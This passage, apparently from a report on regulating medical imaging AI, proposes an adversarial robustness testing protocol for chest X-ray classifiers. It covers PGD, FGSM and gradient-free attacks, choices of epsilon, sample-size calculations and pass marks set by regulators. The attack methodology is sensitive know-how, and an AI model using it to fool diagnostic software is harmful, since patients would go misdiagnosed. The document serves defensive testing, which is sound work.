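The following steps would avoid most of the problems in the published experiments.

1. State what the attacker knows and where the change happens. Give ε as a share of the stored file's full intensity range. Alter a single greyscale image, round it to values that the file can hold, and send it through the product's own shrinking and normalisation. Many hospital files have 4,096 grey levels, so the smallest possible change is one-sixteenth of a level in an 8-bit image.
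2. Start the sweep of ε below the first failure. Gabriel and Yusuf's 14 equal steps up to 0.3 were too coarse for this. Doubling is more useful: 0.125/255, 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and so on up to 8/255. If accuracy has already fallen at the smallest value, go lower.
3. Use FGSM as a quick check, then PGD from several random starting points. Add steps until the result stops changing, and check this at every ε. Ghamizi and colleagues found little difference between 5 and 50 steps at 0.5/255, but larger budgets may need more.
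4. Add an attack that doesn't use gradients, in case the product hides them. If it has a defence, also attack the defence and classifier together, averaging over any random choices that the defence makes.
5. Include the control with shuffled perturbations, to catch errors in the test code.
6. Test every defence on clean images as well as attacked ones, and report the same figures without the defence.
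7. Report sensitivity for each disease at the threshold that clinicians will use, fixed before the test. Attack images with the disease to hide it and images without it to add it.
8. If the manufacturer claims a certificate, report certified accuracy at each radius, with the noise level, the number of noisy copies, the permitted failure probability and the share of abstentions.
9. Report ordinary faults such as blur and bad exposure separately. A classifier that scores 95% on blurred images and 0% under PGD has an average of 47.5%, which describes neither situation.
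10. Check the image integrity controls by changing one pixel in a signed file. The software should reject the file and alert someone.
11. Repeat the tests after any change to the weights, the thresholds or the way the software prepares images.

The test should score each image by its worst result across all attacks. If PGD and a gradient-free attack each fool 20% of images, an attacker who can try both will fool between 20% and 40%, depending on the overlap. An image that fails at one ε should also count as a failure at every larger ε, because the larger limit still allows the smaller perturbation. This rule prevents the rise in robust accuracy with ε that appeared in both Ghamizi and colleagues' experiment and the audit.

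Designers often miss the attack that breaks their own defence, so at least some of the testers should be outsiders. The FDA already asks for penetration test reports that state the testers' independence and expertise, along with the test's scope, length and methods. An adversarial test report could follow the same format.

US manufacturers could use an existing procedure for the retesting step. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes plans that let a manufacturer agree on future changes to an AI device with the agency in advance. Such a plan could include the adversarial tests that each retrained version must repeat.

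### How many images

To estimate a proportion p to within ±d with 95% confidence, a test needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

images. For a robust accuracy of 90% and a margin of two percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 864.

A different calculation applies if the classifier makes no errors on the test. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n images is (1 − f)ⁿ. With n = 150, the size of the audit's test, that chance falls to 5% when f is about 2%. A classifier with a perfect score could therefore still fail on roughly one image in 50.

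| What the test should show | Images needed |
|---|---|
| Robust accuracy near 90%, within ±5 points | about 140 |
| Robust accuracy near 90%, within ±2 points | about 864 |
| Robust accuracy near 90%, within ±1 point | about 3,460 |
| Failure rate below 2%, if no image fails | about 150 |
| Failure rate below 1%, if no image fails | about 300 |
| Failure rate below 0.1%, if no image fails | about 3,000 |

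Sensitivity is measured only on images that show the disease. Measuring a sensitivity near 90% to within two percentage points takes about 864 pneumonia images. At the pneumonia rate in ChestX-ray14, a hospital would need to collect about 72,000 radiographs to find that many. Testers will therefore have to select positive cases deliberately and, for rare findings, accept a margin of five percentage points. They should use one image per patient, because several images of the same person don't provide independent evidence.

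Testing against a pass mark requires its own sample-size calculation. Suppose sensitivity under attack has to be above 90%, and the product's true sensitivity under attack is 93%. A test with about 560 positive images would have an 80% chance of showing that the product passes, at the usual 5% significance level. A product whose true sensitivity is only just above 90% would need many more images.

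Retesting an updated classifier takes fewer images if the old and new versions are tested on the same ones. Suppose an update lowers robust accuracy from 90% to 88%, and on 6% of images one version is right and the other is wrong. Testing both versions on the same set of about 1,200 images would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Testing each version on a separate set would require about 3,800 images per set for the same chance. The developers shouldn't see the test images, because they may tune the update to them.

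The test needs only modest computing power. Running PGD on 864 images at seven values of ε, with 50 steps from each of five starting points, takes about 1.5 million gradient computations. One modern graphics card could probably do this in an hour or so for a network the size of DenseNet-121. An adaptive attack that averages over 20 random copies would take about 20 times as long.

More images reduce only the sampling error. A weak attack on 10,000 radiographs will give a very precise figure that is still too high.

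### Who should set the pass mark

The manufacturer can propose the pass mark, as it does for ordinary accuracy, but it has an interest in a low one, so the regulator should approve the mark before anyone runs the attack. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices asks manufacturers to set success criteria before a study, justify them clinically and explain the sample size, and the same approach would work here. Radiologists and the doctors who treat the disease should judge how much harm each error does, and security specialists should choose which attacker the test assumes.

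Choosing ε requires both groups, because the right value depends on how large a change a radiologist would miss without the original image for comparison. A small reader study on the product's own images could measure that.

The pass mark should then depend on what happens after the software gives a wrong answer. Suppose clinicians decide that an attack may cause a missed diagnosis in at most 10% of the patients it targets. If nobody checks the software, its sensitivity under attack must be at least 90%. If a radiologist reads every image and misses a third of the cancers that the software wrongly clears, close to the worst result in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, a sensitivity of 70% would be enough. The software would fail on 30% of attacked patients, and the radiologist would miss a third of those, or 10%. A cautious regulator would ask for more than 70%, because the estimate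 of a third is imprecise and the calculation leaves out the cancers that radiologists miss even when the software is right.

Software that sorts urgent cases needs to meet a higher standard for pneumothorax than for lung nodules, even if a radiologist eventually reads every image, because a day's delay is far more dangerous for a patient with a large pneumothorax than for one with a lung nodule.

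The same product may also need different marks in different places. The decision-support system that prompted Gabriel and Yusuf's audit serves community health workers in 264 primary health centres in Oyo State, Nigeria. If a centre like these used a chest X-ray classifier with no radiologist to check it, the 90% figure would apply instead of the 70%. A health ministry can ask for that without new legislation by making the test results a condition of purchase.
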